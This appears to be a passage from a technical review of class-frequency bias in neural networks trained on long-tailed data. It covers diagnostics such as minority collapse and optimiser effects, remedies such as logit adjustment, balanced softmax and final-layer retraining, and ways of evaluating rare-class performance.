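Rare classes receive the same push between their few appearances. This happens on a large scale in language models, which choose each next piece of text, or token, from a fixed vocabulary, so every token is a class. *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens* (2021) split the gradient for rare tokens into parts, switched off some of them during training, and found that the poor weight vectors were caused mainly by the push away from contexts where the correct token was a common one.

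Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, turned this into a practical check. They averaged the output weight vectors of tokens known to be unused and measured how much the direction of every other token's vector differed from that average. In OLMo, a language model with public training data, this difference correlated strongly with how often a token appeared in training, over ten orders of magnitude.

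An experimenter can do the same with an image classifier by adding ten dummy outputs that match no class. If a rare class's weight vector has a cosine near 1 with the average dummy vector, training has mostly pushed that class's output down, and the final layer has learned little about the class. To test classes the model has not yet seen, the experimenter can do a second run that leaves each class's output out of the softmax until the class first appears. If the class's probability on new inputs stays near its neutral value once its output is restored, the downward push caused the fall seen in the first run.

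### What a fitted bias term guarantees

The same gradient leads to a result that seems to protect rare classes. Changing a class's bias term changes its logit by the same amount for every image, so the slope of the average loss with respect to that bias term is the average of p_k minus the label. At the minimum this slope is zero, which means that

average of p_k over the training images = share of training images in class k

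This holds for a fully trained model with ordinary cross-entropy and no penalty on the bias terms. But the average doesn't determine how the probability is distributed across images.

Suppose the training data has 990 images of cats and 10 of lynxes. Network A assigns every image a lynx probability of 0.01, so it doesn't distinguish the two classes at all. Network B separates them almost perfectly, assigning a lynx probability of 0.91 to each lynx image and about 0.0009 to each cat image. Both networks' lynx probabilities still average 0.01 over the training data, as required.

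The guarantee also doesn't extend to new images. If B has memorised its ten lynxes, it might give new ones a lynx probability of only 0.05. Its average lynx probability on new data with the same proportions would then fall to about 0.0014, a seventh of the true frequency. The experimenter can therefore compare average probabilities with class frequencies on new natural data. If the average for tail classes is well below their true frequency, the model underrates them by more than the prior justifies. Network A would pass this test, so the ranking check is needed too.

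*Prior2Posterior* (2024) argues that a network of limited capacity can have an effective prior that differs from the class frequencies, and estimates this prior from the network's predictions. Subtracting the logarithm of the training frequencies may therefore leave some of the bias in a model that fails the comparison of averages.

### Short and merged weight vectors

A rare class's weight vector often ends up short because few training images pull it toward their features. A logit depends on the vector's length as well as its direction. Suppose an image's feature vector has length 5. The cat weight vector has length 2 and a cosine of 0.5 with the features, which gives a logit of 5. The lynx weight vector has length 1 and a cosine of 0.8, which gives a logit of 4. The network predicts "cat", although the features are closer in direction to the lynx vector. To test for this, the experimenter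 can plot vector length against class frequency and classify the test images again using only the cosines.

The bias in the final layer can come from the directions of the weight vectors as well as their lengths. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline for Long-Tailed Recognition*, used a classifier that ignores length and a loss that already allows for class frequencies, then froze the features and retrained only the final layer on balanced batches. Accuracy on rare classes rose by 5.2 percentage points on CIFAR-100-LT, 6.9 on ImageNet-LT and 9.8 on Places-LT, a collection of scenes. Differences in length cannot explain these gains, because the classifier ignored length.

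In extreme cases, the vectors of different rare classes merge. Fang, He and colleagues (2021) named this minority collapse in *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*. They analysed a simplified network in which each training image's features can take any value, within limits on the overall size of the features and weights. Every frequent class had the same number of images, and every rare class had the same smaller number. As the ratio between these numbers grew, the rare classes' vectors moved closer together, and in numerical solutions they became identical at a finite ratio. The formal proof covers only the limit of an infinite ratio. Li and colleagues credit Hong and Ling with later finding the exact threshold.

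The rare classes' vectors merge because keeping them apart uses some of the limited weight size but reduces the loss only on rare images. When those images make up a small enough share of the data, the network lowers its average loss more by using that size to separate frequent classes. Once the vectors merge, the network gives all rare classes equal probability for any input, so it can't reliably classify even the rare images it was trained on.

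Fang and colleagues confirmed the prediction in two kinds of network trained on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. In another experiment, they kept five or six training images per rare class and added images only to the frequent classes. Test accuracy on the rare classes fell when the ratio of frequent-class to rare-class images reached 1,000. Van Horn and Perona saw no such harm to rare bird species at a ratio of 100. The two results are compatible if collapse begins somewhere between those ratios. However, neither number is a general rule, because the threshold also depends on the number of classes and how tightly training limits the weights.

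In a 2026 paper, Li and colleagues prove that the even spacing seen with a balanced dataset returns if training averages the loss within each class first and then across classes. For ten classes, even spacing means a cosine of −0.11 between every pair of vectors. They tested this on a version of CIFAR-10 with an imbalance ratio of 100, using the loss that scores each class separately. Ordinary averaging produced cosines from about −0.3 for the largest classes to 0.1 for the smallest, while averaging by class brought them all close to −0.11. The merging therefore comes from the small weight of rare classes in the average loss, and not directly from having few images. These measurements describe the weights and the training images, so even spacing doesn't guarantee that the model will recognise new images of a rare class.

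*Optimal Representations for Generalized Contrastive Learning with Imbalanced Datasets* (2026) proves that minority collapse also occurs in contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar examples similar features. With one large class and several equally small ones, collapse occurs if the large class holds 93 percent of the examples. In a power law over many classes, the most frequent class reaches that share only if the exponent is above 4, but collapse may begin at a lower share.

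These proofs assume two class sizes, or one large class, but a power law has many sizes. At α = 1.5, the most frequent class is 1,000 times as common as the class at rank 100, so the weight vectors of many tail classes could well merge. To test for this, one can calculate the cosine between every pair of tail weight vectors and check whether training accuracy on those classes can reach 100 percent. If the weight vectors have merged but the classes' average features are distinct, the fault is in the final layer.

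### Weak features and memorised examples

The earlier layers can also fail to extract the features that distinguish a rare class. Molahasani, Greenspan and Etemad (2023) prove in *On the Relationship Between Continual Learning and Long-Tailed Recognition* that the weights of a network trained on skewed data are close to those of a network trained only on the frequent classes. The bound on the distance is inversely proportional to the square root of the imbalance ratio, so quadrupling the ratio halves the bound. For deep networks, the proof relies on assumptions about the shape of the loss near its minima.

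A network can be close to a head-only network without harm, since features that distinguish cats from dogs may also help with lynxes. To test this, the experimenter can freeze the features and train a new final layer on a large, balanced set of unseen images. If the network then recognises lynxes well, the original final layer was at fault; if it still fails, the features lack the necessary information. Using only the original training images would make the test less clear, because a rare class's five images may be too few to fit a good final layer.

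A network that has memorised its rare training images recognises them by accidental details and fails on new images of the same classes. The clearest sign is a much larger gap between training and test accuracy for tail classes than for head classes. A stricter test is to remove one photograph, such as one of a lynx, from the training data, retrain the network several times and check how often it still classifies that photograph correctly. If the network nearly always succeeds when trained on the photograph and fails when trained without it, it has memorised the photograph.

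Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, cite work by Feldman suggesting that long-tailed data may require some memorisation. If the training set has only one photograph of a lynx in snow, a network may have to memorise it to recognise a similar one later. Preventing memorisation could then lower tail accuracy.

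### Slow progress under gradient descent

A network may also do badly on rare classes because training stopped before it had fitted them. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the slope of the average loss, and a rare class contributes little to that average. Adam, a widely used alternative, divides each change by a running estimate of the slope's usual size, so weights with small slopes still change reasonably fast.

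Kunstner and colleagues illustrate the difference with a simplified problem in which each class has one weight and its own loss. With step size s and class frequency π, each step of gradient descent multiplies a class's remaining error by 1 − sπ. Training on the most common class becomes unstable if the step size goes much above 1 divided by that class's frequency. A step size of 1 divided by that frequency fits the most common class in one step. With 1,000 classes at α = 1.5, the same step size takes about 690 steps to halve the error for the class at rank 100 and 21,900 for the class at rank 1,000. A method that uses only the sign of each slope, a simple stand-in for Adam, makes equal progress on all classes.

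The same pattern appeared in real networks. One experiment combined the ten digit classes of MNIST, with about 5,000 images each, with roughly 10,000 new classes of five images each, made by stamping barcodes on copies of the digits. Gradient descent made almost no progress on the rare classes, which held half of the images, while Adam improved on both halves. A ResNet18 trained on ImageNet images whose class frequencies followed a power law with an exponent of 1 also learned the rare classes more slowly with gradient descent than with Adam, although the two methods performed similarly on a subset with equal class frequencies.

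The model still learned rare classes slowly when every step used the whole dataset, so missing rare classes in small batches can't be the only cause. Skewed class frequencies alone don't always slow learning, since gradient descent can fit all classes quickly if the inputs have almost nothing in common. When the model has a bias term, the loss on rare classes first rises, so a model that stopped training early can look especially biased toward frequent classes. Most of these results concern training loss, and Adam may fit a rare class's training examples without making the network better at recognising new ones.

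Kunstner and Bach (2025) qualify the finding in *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models*, which studies a simpler model that predicts the next word from the current one. A power-law exponent of 1 is the worst case for gradient descent, because the number of steps needed to reach a small error grows almost in proportion to the number of words, compared with only its square root for the sign-based method. Above an exponent of 1, gradient descent no longer slows down as the vocabulary grows, and the sign-based method scales worse.

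At α = 1.5, a few frequent classes dominate the average loss, so it can fall quickly while rare classes remain unlearned. The experimenter should therefore plot training loss separately for groups of classes with similar frequencies, then repeat the run with Adam, tuning the step size for each optimiser. If the training loss on rare classes falls much further under Adam, the original optimiser was partly responsible for the bias.

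A shortage of data can leave the same visible cut-off between learned and unlearned classes. *Effective Frontiers* (Zou, Gong and colleagues, 2026) models learning as working down a power law from frequent patterns to rare ones, and assumes that each pattern needs a minimum number of examples. With 10,000 draws from 1,000 classes at α = 1.5, its formula puts the cut-off at about rank 249 if a class needs one example, 54 if it needs ten, and 12 if it needs a hundred. Too few training steps also produce a cut-off in this theory. To tell the two causes apart, the experimenter can train for longer on the same images. Training was too short if test accuracy then improves for classes beyond the cut-off, whereas the data was too scarce if only new images help.

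### The order of the checks

The cheap checks come first, because they need only the finished model.

1. On new images with natural frequencies, check calibration and compare average probabilities with class frequencies. Group the tail classes, since one rare class will have too few images. If the probabilities are accurate, the model's use of the prior is justified for data with those frequencies, even if it could still learn to separate the classes better.
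2. On a balanced test set, run the ranking check between each tail class and the head class that most often replaces it. If the ranking is good, subtract the logarithms of the training frequencies and compare tail accuracy with that of the matched uniform run. Similar accuracy means that the prior explains most of the bias. If the ranking is good but accuracy stays low, check the calibration and the lengths of the weight vectors.
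3. If the ranking is poor, measure accuracy on the tail's training images. Low training accuracy means that the network has not fitted the class. Train for longer or with Adam, then look for weight vectors that have merged with each other or with the dummy outputs.
4. If training accuracy is high but the ranking on new images is poor, freeze the features and fit a new final layer on images held back for this purpose. A large improvement points to the old final layer, and a small one points to weak features or memorised examples.

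Suppose a network trained on 30 times as many cats as lynxes labels 50 of 100 test lynxes "cat". Each lynx can be paired with each cat and the two ranked by their lynx logit minus their cat logit. If the lynx ranks higher in 97 percent of pairs, the network has learned to tell the animals apart, and most of the errors may come from the prior, which shifts the difference in logits by log 30, or 3.4, in favour of "cat". If the figure is only 75 percent, removing the prior will correct some of the lynxes but also make the network label many cats "lynx". If the network in this second case classifies all its training lynxes correctly, it needs better features or more varied photographs of lynxes.

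## Correcting the bias

A remedy for frequency bias works only if it acts on the cause. For example, shifting the scores can cancel the class prior, but it can't help a network recognize a rare class whose features it hasn't learned. Most remedies also lower accuracy on frequent classes, because they move borderline images from those classes to rare ones, and some of those images do belong to the frequent classes.

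### Changing the scores

Logit adjustment removes the effect of the class prior and nothing else. Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, set out to minimise the balanced error, which is the average of the classes' separate error rates. The best classifier by this measure picks the class under which the image is most likely, however common that class is. One way to approximate it is to train as usual and then correct each logit:

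adjusted logit of class y = z_y − τ · log π_y

Here z_y is the original logit, π_y is the class's share of the training examples, and τ, normally 1, sets the strength of the correction.

The earlier image is 20 times as likely under a tail class as under a head class that is 100 times as frequent, which gives the tail class a probability of about 17 percent. The correction raises the tail logit by log 100, or 4.61, relative to the head logit. The tail logit then exceeds the head logit by 3.00, so the odds are 20 to 1 in favor of the tail class and its probability rises to 95 percent.

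The other way is to put the frequencies into the loss:

L = −log [ π_y^τ · e^(z_y) / Σⱼ π_j^τ · e^(z_j) ]

In *Balanced Meta-Softmax for Long-Tailed Visual Recognition*, Ren, Yu and colleagues (2020) derived the same loss with τ = 1 and called it balanced softmax. The network's probabilities include the class frequencies during training but not during testing. In the example, the network fits the training data when it gives the tail class a probability of 17 percent with the frequencies included. This requires a raw tail logit 3.00 above the raw head logit, so the tail class gets a probability of 95 percent at test time.

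Balanced softmax increases the loss most for images from rare classes. Suppose a head class has 100 times as many training images as a tail class, and the network gives both classes equal logits for a tail image. Ordinary softmax assigns the tail class a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69. Balanced softmax assigns it 1/101, for a loss of 4.62, so training keeps raising the tail logit until it is well above the head logit.

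Menon and colleagues compared both versions with ordinary training. The table shows balanced error in percent.

| Method | CIFAR-10-LT | CIFAR-100-LT | ImageNet-LT | iNaturalist 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 27.2 | 61.6 | 53.1 | 38.7 |
| Adjustment after training, τ = 1 | 22.6 | 58.2 | 49.7 | 34.0 |
| Adjustment after training, best τ | 19.1 | 57.9 | 49.6 | 33.8 |
| Adjustment in the loss, τ = 1 | 22.3 | 56.1 | 48.9 | 33.6 |

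The improvement leaves most of the error in place. On CIFAR-100-LT, the better version removes 5.5 of the 61.6 points of error, so the prior accounts for only a small part of the error there.

Tuning τ made a clear difference only on CIFAR-10-LT. Tuning should matter most when a network is overconfident. In the earlier example of a network that doubles all its logits, correcting with τ = 1 still gives "head" as the answer, whereas τ = 2 gives odds of 25 to 1 in favour of the tail class. The experimenter should choose τ on held-out images, not on the test set.

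*Prior2Posterior* corrects with the network's effective prior instead of the training counts. Added to methods that already deal with imbalance, this raised accuracy by 0.2 to 1.5 points on ImageNet-LT and by 0.4 to 1.7 on iNaturalist. *Neural Prior Estimation* (2026) learns the prior from the network's features. Its estimates follow the order of the class frequencies on CIFAR-100-LT, but they also depend on the geometry of the features. With a power-law sampler, the experimenter knows the exact class probabilities, which are safer to correct with than counts for classes that have come up only once or twice.

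Correcting the bias moderately reduces accuracy on frequent classes. In experiments that Terven and colleagues published in July 2026, balanced softmax lowered accuracy on the frequent classes of CIFAR-100-LT by 4 percentage points and raised it on the rare classes by 10.

### When the frequencies stay skewed

Logit adjustment as Menon and colleagues define it assumes that every class matters equally at test time. The general form adds the logarithm of each class's frequency in use:

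adjusted logit of class y = z_y − log π_y(training) + log π_y(use)

If the head class is only ten times as common when the model is used, the odds in the example become 2 to 1 for the tail class, or 67 percent. If it is still 100 times as common, the last two terms cancel and no correction is needed. In that case, among 600 images with evidence this strong, the uncorrected model would get 100 wrong and the fully corrected model would get 500 wrong.

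*Long-tailed Visual Recognition via Gaussian Clouded Logit Adjustment* (2023) describes LADE, a method that fits the logits to the class frequencies of the test set, so the test set can be skewed too.

Some errors are worse than others, which is a separate reason to favour a rare class. In the example, the tail class has a true probability of one in six under the natural frequencies, so answering "tail" is sensible if missing a tail case is more than five times as bad as a false alarm, as it may be for a dangerous disease. An engineer who knows how bad each error is should include that directly in the decision. With a prior of 100 to 1, treating all classes as equally frequent amounts to guessing that a missed tail case is 100 times as bad as a false alarm.

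### Changing the draws or the loss weights

Two older remedies make rare classes count for more during training. Balanced sampling draws every class equally often, and loss weighting multiplies the loss on each image by the inverse of its class's frequency. Both equalise the prior. Without them, rare classes contribute little to the average loss, so the classifier learns them slowly and their weight vectors can merge. A correction after training can't remove this cause of the bias.

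Neither remedy adds new images, however. CIFAR-100-LT has 10,847 training images, so balanced sampling draws from each of the 100 classes about 108 times per epoch. The smallest class has five images, so each is drawn about 22 times per epoch, or more than 4,300 times in 200 epochs. The network can fit them by memorising accidental details. Each image of the largest class is drawn about 43 times in those 200 epochs instead of 200 times, so training makes less use of the most varied images.

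Ren and colleagues compared these remedies on datasets with an imbalance ratio of 100. The table shows percent accuracy on balanced test sets.

| Method | CIFAR-10-LT | CIFAR-100-LT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 77.4 | 45.3 |
| Balanced sampling | 77.8 | 42.6 |
| Loss weighting | 78.6 | 42.3 |
| Balanced softmax | 83.1 | 50.3 |

Balanced sampling and loss weighting helped slightly on CIFAR-10-LT, whose smallest class has 50 images, but made results worse on CIFAR-100-LT, whose smallest has five. Overfitting would produce this pattern. Loss weighting also makes training unstable when an occasional image gets a very large weight, as Ren and colleagues note. Menon and colleagues explain that weighting does little when a network can separate its training classes completely, because once the network fits every training image, the loss is close to zero whatever the weights.

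Other ways of balancing the classes are limited by the same shortage. *Long-Tailed Recognition via Information-Preservable Two-Stage Learning* argues that artificial images of rare classes tend to lack variety, and that discarding images of frequent classes loses information.

Combining balanced sampling with balanced softmax corrects for the class prior twice. Balanced sampling already makes the classes equally frequent, so the loss compensates for a skew that is no longer there. An image 20 times as likely under the head class should get odds of 20 to 1 for "head", but a fully trained network would give 5 to 1 for "tail". *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023) measured the effect on CIFAR-100-LT, using its own image augmentation in every case.

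| Percent accuracy | Frequent classes | Medium classes | Rare classes | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced sampling | 64.3 | 49.7 | 18.2 | 45.8 |
| Logit adjustment | 62.4 | 48.8 | 26.1 | 47.2 |
| Both | 48.7 | 51.0 | 31.4 | 45.0 |

Adding balanced sampling to logit adjustment improved results on rare classes by 5 points but worsened them on frequent classes by 14. Menon and colleagues warn against a similar mistake, which is to train with the adjusted loss and then adjust the logits again afterward.

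Very steep skews may still require some change to how examples are drawn. Ren and colleagues tested LVIS, a set of images of everyday scenes in which a network must outline each object. Its most common class has about 26,000 times as many examples as its rarest, close to the ratio of 31,600 in a power law over 1,000 classes at α = 1.5. Balanced softmax alone was hard to train on such data because the rarest classes hardly ever came up. Ren and colleagues therefore had the training procedure learn how much weight to give each class by checking the network on balanced batches. Average precision, a standard score for this task, rose from 16.2 to 19.6 on rare classes and fell from 28.8 to 27.5 on frequent ones.

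### Retraining the final layer

If the features are good and the final layer causes the bias, the experimenter can retrain only that layer. The usual procedure is to train the whole network on the skewed data, freeze everything except the final layer, and retrain that layer on class-balanced samples. Balanced sampling still repeats images from the rare classes, but the repetition can't distort the frozen features.

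Terven and colleagues tested two-stage training with and without balanced softmax. In their own version, the first stage trains the whole network with balanced softmax for 200 epochs. The second stage trains only the final layer for 40 epochs, on batches that usually contain eight images from each of 16 classes. This second stage added 7 to 9 percent to the training time on the two larger datasets. Each cell in the table gives percent accuracy on many-shot (frequent), medium-shot (less frequent) and few-shot (rare) classes, averaged over three runs.

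| Training | CIFAR-10-LT | CIFAR-100-LT | ImageNet-LT | Places-LT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.6 / 70.3 / 53.4 | 65.9 / 36.2 / 9.9 | 68.8 / 47.0 / 22.4 | 39.2 / 18.5 / 6.6 |
| Ordinary, then new final layer | 87.7 / 72.4 / 62.2 | 64.7 / 39.3 / 14.8 | 65.2 / 50.5 / 32.5 | 39.0 / 25.3 / 13.7 |
| Balanced softmax | 88.8 / 72.0 / 64.3 | 61.9 / 40.4 / 19.9 | 63.6 / 51.4 / 38.2 | 36.8 / 27.5 / 18.6 |
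| Balanced softmax, then retrained final layer | 87.3 / 74.1 / 70.2 | 57.2 / 41.0 / 25.1 | 54.5 / 48.5 / 45.1 | 26.2 / 30.5 / 28.4 |

After ordinary training, a new final layer doubled accuracy on rare classes in Places-LT and lowered accuracy on frequent classes by only 0.3 points. After training with balanced softmax, a new final layer also improved accuracy on rare classes, but lowered it on frequent classes by 1.4 to 10.6 points. Overall accuracy rose slightly on three datasets and fell on ImageNet-LT, from 51.0 to 49.4 percent.

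Terven and colleagues attribute the gains to the equal exposure that rare classes get in the second stage. Over-correction could also explain them, because the second stage draws classes equally and keeps the original frequencies in the loss, which is the double correction described above. On Places-LT, the frequent classes ended up less accurate than the rare ones. Terven and colleagues did not try a different loss in the second stage, and repeating it with ordinary cross-entropy would help to show which explanation is right. It would also help to raise τ on the first-stage model until its frequent classes lose as much accuracy as they did in the second stage, then compare the two models on the rare classes.

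Two details limit comparison with other papers. Terven and colleagues define few-shot classes as those with 20 images or fewer, but on the three larger datasets their overall scores are almost exactly the plain average of the three groups' scores. This suggests that each group holds a third of the classes, which on ImageNet-LT would count many easier classes as few-shot. Their balanced-softmax network also scores only 40.7 percent on CIFAR-100-LT before retraining, while Ren and colleagues reached 50.3 percent with the same loss and imbalance ratio, and retraining may add less to a stronger network.

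Both corrections would lower overall accuracy if deployment kept the training frequencies. If each group is a third of the classes of CIFAR-100-LT, the groups hold about 79, 17 and 4 percent of the training images. Weighting the same group accuracies by those shares gives an overall accuracy of roughly 59 percent for ordinary training, 57 for balanced softmax and 53 after retraining. On the balanced test set the order is reversed, with 37 percent for ordinary training and 41 for both balanced softmax and retraining, which is slightly ahead.

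Another fix for the final layer, which takes less compute, divides each logit by the length of its class's weight vector. This corrects only the bias caused by rare classes having shorter vectors. Menon and colleagues found that vector length increased with class frequency in networks trained by gradient descent with momentum. With Adam, length was unrelated to frequency or decreased with it, so the division didn't help. Even with gradient descent, dividing by the full length raised the error on iNaturalist from 38.7 to 48.1 percent, although a tuned version lowered it to 34.1. Division also can't raise a negative logit above a positive one, whereas an additive correction can.

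### What better training can't recover

A network may still have poor features after its final layer is corrected. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scarcity*, measured how much further training of the features helps once the final layer is corrected. They varied the number of different images in a rare class and how often the network drew from that class while learning its features, two things that normally change together in long-tailed datasets. They then corrected the final layer and continued training in two ways, once with the features frozen and once with the whole network trainable. Both runs used the same balanced batches.

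With five images per rare class on CIFAR-100, unfreezing the features raised rare-class accuracy by 1.6 to 1.9 points when the original training data was long-tailed, but by at most 0.3 points when it was balanced. In the long-tailed case, accuracy on frequent classes also rose, by 0.4 points. Results were similar on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet with larger photographs.

The shortage of images had a far larger effect. With balanced draws throughout, cutting rare classes from 50 images to five lowered their accuracy from 62.1 to 40.8 percent. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest a limit to how much any correction can help when a class has only five images.

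Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition*, give as one reason that a rare class's few photographs often share a setting, so a network can learn the setting instead of the object. They mapped the image regions that contribute most to a label, both for a network trained on CIFAR-100-LT and for one trained on the full, balanced dataset. The two networks' maps matched closely for frequent classes and much less for rare ones. In an example from another dataset, the network recognised a speedboat largely by the sea around it.

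Raising the logit for "speedboat" would not correct this, because it would raise the speedboat score of every other picture of the sea by the same amount. Wan and colleagues instead use the network's maps for the frequent classes to which it assigns the highest probabilities. For images of rare classes, these maps were closer to the balanced network's maps than the maps for the correct class were. Their method therefore trains the rare class to rely on regions similar to those in the frequent-class maps.

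### Starting from a pretrained model

Pretraining addresses the shortage of images directly, because the network has already learned features from a very large collection. In the streams that Raghavan and colleagues tested in 2025, long-tailed class sizes lowered the scores of the best pretrained methods by less than 5 points. Other pretrained methods lost much more, so how the engineer adapts the network also matters.

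*Backpropagation-Free Test-Time Adaptation via Probabilistic Gaussian Alignment* (2025) compares accuracy by class frequency more directly, testing the pretrained model CLIP on a subset of ImageNet whose class frequencies follow a power law. CLIP's accuracy was 68.4 percent on both head and tail classes and 69.7 percent on medium ones, so it had no tail deficit.

But these classes may have been common in CLIP's pretraining data, and the figures don't measure how well CLIP classifies things that were also rare in that data. The paper also reports that tail classes with extremely few examples remained difficult when its method adapted CLIP to the skewed subset.

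Logit adjustment would be a mistake for the unadapted CLIP model, because it did not learn the subset's class frequencies and so has no such prior to remove. With an imbalance of 100 to 1, subtracting the log frequencies would give the rarest class an unjustified logit advantage of 4.6 over the most frequent one. Adapting the model can also lower its accuracy on head classes, as happened with the aerial scenes.

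Further training on skewed data can bring the deficit back. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model: Heavy Fine-Tuning Hurts* (2023) reports that changing all the weights of a large pretrained model can lower accuracy on rare classes. The paper attributes part of the problem to the logit-adjusted loss, which assumes that a class's test images are distributed like its training images. This assumption fails when a class has only a handful of training images, because new images of that class remain widely scattered. The paper proposes changing only a small part of the model instead.

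Pretraining doesn't guarantee that a network will recognise rare classes in new surroundings. Liu and Burghardt's camera-trap network was pretrained and still missed every horse in the second collection. More varied photographs of horses would probably help more there than a larger correction for the bias.

### Correcting scores in a stream

In a stream, the class prior changes during training, so a correction fixed at the start soon becomes wrong. New classes arrive, old ones return less often, and more and more classes share a fixed-size replay buffer.

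Suppose each phase introduces ten classes and every batch is half new images and half stored images of old classes. In the second phase there are ten old classes, so old and new classes are equally frequent and need no correction. In the tenth phase, 90 old classes share the stored half of the batch. Each new class is therefore nine times as frequent as each old one, and the logits need a correction of log 9, or about 2.2.

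*Online Continual Learning via Logit Adjusted Softmax* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2023) estimates the current class prior by counting labels over the last several batches, including replayed images, and uses these counts in the logit-adjusted loss in place of fixed frequencies. A shorter window follows changes in the prior faster but gives noisier counts.

They tested the method on CIFAR-100 in ten phases. Ordinary replay assigned about 38 percent of the test images to the newest ten classes, though only 10 percent belonged to them, so at least 28 percent of the test images were wrongly assigned to those classes. With the correction, the predicted shares came close to the true ones. On CIFAR-10, the method beat the best competitor by 4.6 points.

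As a side effect, counting labels stops training from pushing down a class's logit while that class is absent from the window. The class's estimated frequency is then zero, so it drops out of the softmax. Tscheschner and colleagues got a similar benefit by restricting the loss to the classes present in each phase.

*AdaPrior* (2026) estimates the prior from the network's predictions instead of from labels. After each batch it updates a running average:

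new estimate = (1 − β) · old estimate + β · average prediction on the batch

With β = 0.05 (the paper uses 0.03 to 0.07), the estimate takes about 14 batches to adjust halfway to a sudden change. Training adds the logarithm of this estimate to the logits in the loss, and a second correction after training removes any remaining bias. Unlike a fixed correction, the second one shrinks to nothing if the network's average predictions already match the target frequencies. Its strength is set by a search on validation images, which may be hard to spare when a class has only five images.

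The benefit depends on the method being corrected. On CIFAR-100-LT with ten phases in random order, using only the correction after training raised LUCIR's accuracy from 37.5 to 41.9 percent but PODNET's only from 37.9 to 38.4. On a subset of ImageNet with an imbalance ratio of 200 and five phases, LUCIR's accuracy rose from 44.7 to 52.2 percent with the corrected loss and to 53.9 with both steps.

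*AdaPrior* presents predictions as a better guide to the network's bias than class counts, because that bias can drift away from the class frequencies in the data. But the two should often agree, because fitting the bias terms makes a network's average predictions on its training data match those frequencies. Predictions add information mainly while the network is still adjusting to a change in the frequencies.

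A learner trained on a stream tends to favour the newest classes, much as one trained on power-law data favours the most frequent, and correcting this bias lowers accuracy on the newest classes. Anderson and Schooler found that things encountered recently are more likely to come up again soon, so a learner that will be used immediately on the same stream should keep some preference for recent classes. Full correction suits a learner that has to recognise all the classes it has seen with equal accuracy.

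### Classes with no examples

None of these remedies can help with a class that has not yet appeared. Without images of that class, balanced sampling has nothing to draw, loss weighting has no loss to scale, and retraining the final layer has no examples to fit.

Logit adjustment fails in a different way when a class has no training examples. An experimenter who built the sampler can replace the class's zero count with its true probability. For the rarest of 1,000 classes at α = 1.5, this raises the class's logit by 10.4 relative to that of the most frequent class. The increase is the same for every image, so it cannot separate new things from familiar ones, which requires information about the individual image.

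Supplying that information would take a very accurate novelty detector. After 10,000 draws from this sampler, about 2 percent of the next images belong to new classes. If a detector flagged 90 percent of new images and 5 percent of familiar ones, then among 1,000 images it would flag 18 of the 20 new ones and 49 of the 980 familiar ones, so nearly three quarters of the flagged images would be familiar. If the network assigned every flagged image to an unseen class, familiar classes would lose up to 5 points of accuracy. Rare classes would probably lose the most, because the detector would be most likely to mistake their images for new ones. Gandhi and Lake gave their network an oracle that made no such errors.

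Even a perfect novelty detector can't determine which new class an image belongs to. After 10,000 draws, the sampler has typically not yet produced 578 of the 1,000 classes, and a guess among that many labels is nearly always wrong. A mutual exclusivity rule can narrow the choice when a new word and a new object appear together, as in the "dax" task. To apply it, a network would have to detect that the word is new and that the familiar object already has a name, and be able to override the rule for things with two names. Linking the word to the object gives the network its first labelled example of the class, and the remedies for rare classes can then start to work.

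## Testing performance on rare classes

Suppose a classifier has to tell apart 1,000 classes whose frequencies follow a power law with an exponent of 1.5. It labels every image of the 100 most frequent classes correctly and every other image wrongly. It scores about 95 percent on a test set with the same class frequencies, because those 100 classes supply about 95 percent of the images, but only 10 percent on a test set with equal numbers of images per class. A reader who sees only the first score can't tell that the classifier fails on the other 900 classes.

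### Agents in power-law environments

Chan and colleagues built three simulated environments to study this problem. The agents in them learn by reinforcement learning, in which they try actions and receive a reward when they succeed. In the first environment, Zipf's Playroom, an agent stands in a virtual room with three toys and is told to lift one of them. There are 50 toys in all, and their training frequencies follow a power law with an exponent of 3. The tests used toys at their training frequencies, then all 50 toys at equal frequencies, then only the ten rarest.

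The main agent, trained with the standard algorithm IMPALA, lifted the right toy in 99.9 percent of trials when toys appeared as often as they had in training. Its success rate was 65 percent when all toys were equally frequent and 59 percent with the ten rarest. Guessing among three toys is right 33 percent of the time, so an agent that knew 39 percent of the rare toys and guessed at the rest would also score 59 percent.

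The score at training frequencies could hardly have revealed the problem. If the software fills each room by drawing three different toys in turn, the requested toy is one of the ten rarest in only about one trial in 1,800. Failing all of those trials would lower the score by 0.06 percentage points.

The rare-toy test doesn't measure frequency bias, though, because all three toys in the room are rare and the agent can't wrongly choose a frequent one. The low score shows only that the agent knows the rare toys poorly. The test with all 50 toys mixes frequent and rare ones, so one could measure the bias there by counting how often the agent lifts a frequent toy when the instruction names a rare one, but Chan and colleagues report only success rates.

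Ordinary classifiers also do worse on rare items. In a simpler task with two toys, Chan and colleagues trained a classifier to indicate whether the named toy was on the left or the right. It scored 100 percent when toys appeared as often as they had in training, 79 percent when all toys appeared equally often, and 64 percent on the rarest toys, where guessing gives at least 50 percent. A reinforcement-learning agent scored almost the same.

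The second environment, Zipf's Gridworld, has 20 flat maps with 20 objects each, and the agent must reach the object shown in the corner of its view. The frequencies of maps and target objects both follow a power law with an exponent of 2. The rare test combines the four rarest maps with the four rarest objects on each, which together come up about once in 18,000 training episodes. The table shows success rates in percent.

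| Agent | Playroom, all toys equally | Playroom, ten rarest | Gridworld, all equally | Gridworld, rarest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMPALA | 65 | 59 | 69 | 24 |
| IMPALA without memory | 47 | 45 | 77 | 13 |
| IMPALA with transformer memory | 46 | 46 | 82 | 22 |
| IMPALA, also reconstructing images | 66 | 62 | 80 | 29 |

In Gridworld, the agent without memory scored higher than the standard agent when all combinations were tested equally often, but it did about half as well on the rarest ones. Those 16 combinations make up only 4 percent of the equal-frequency test, so even that test's overall score can hide poor performance on them.

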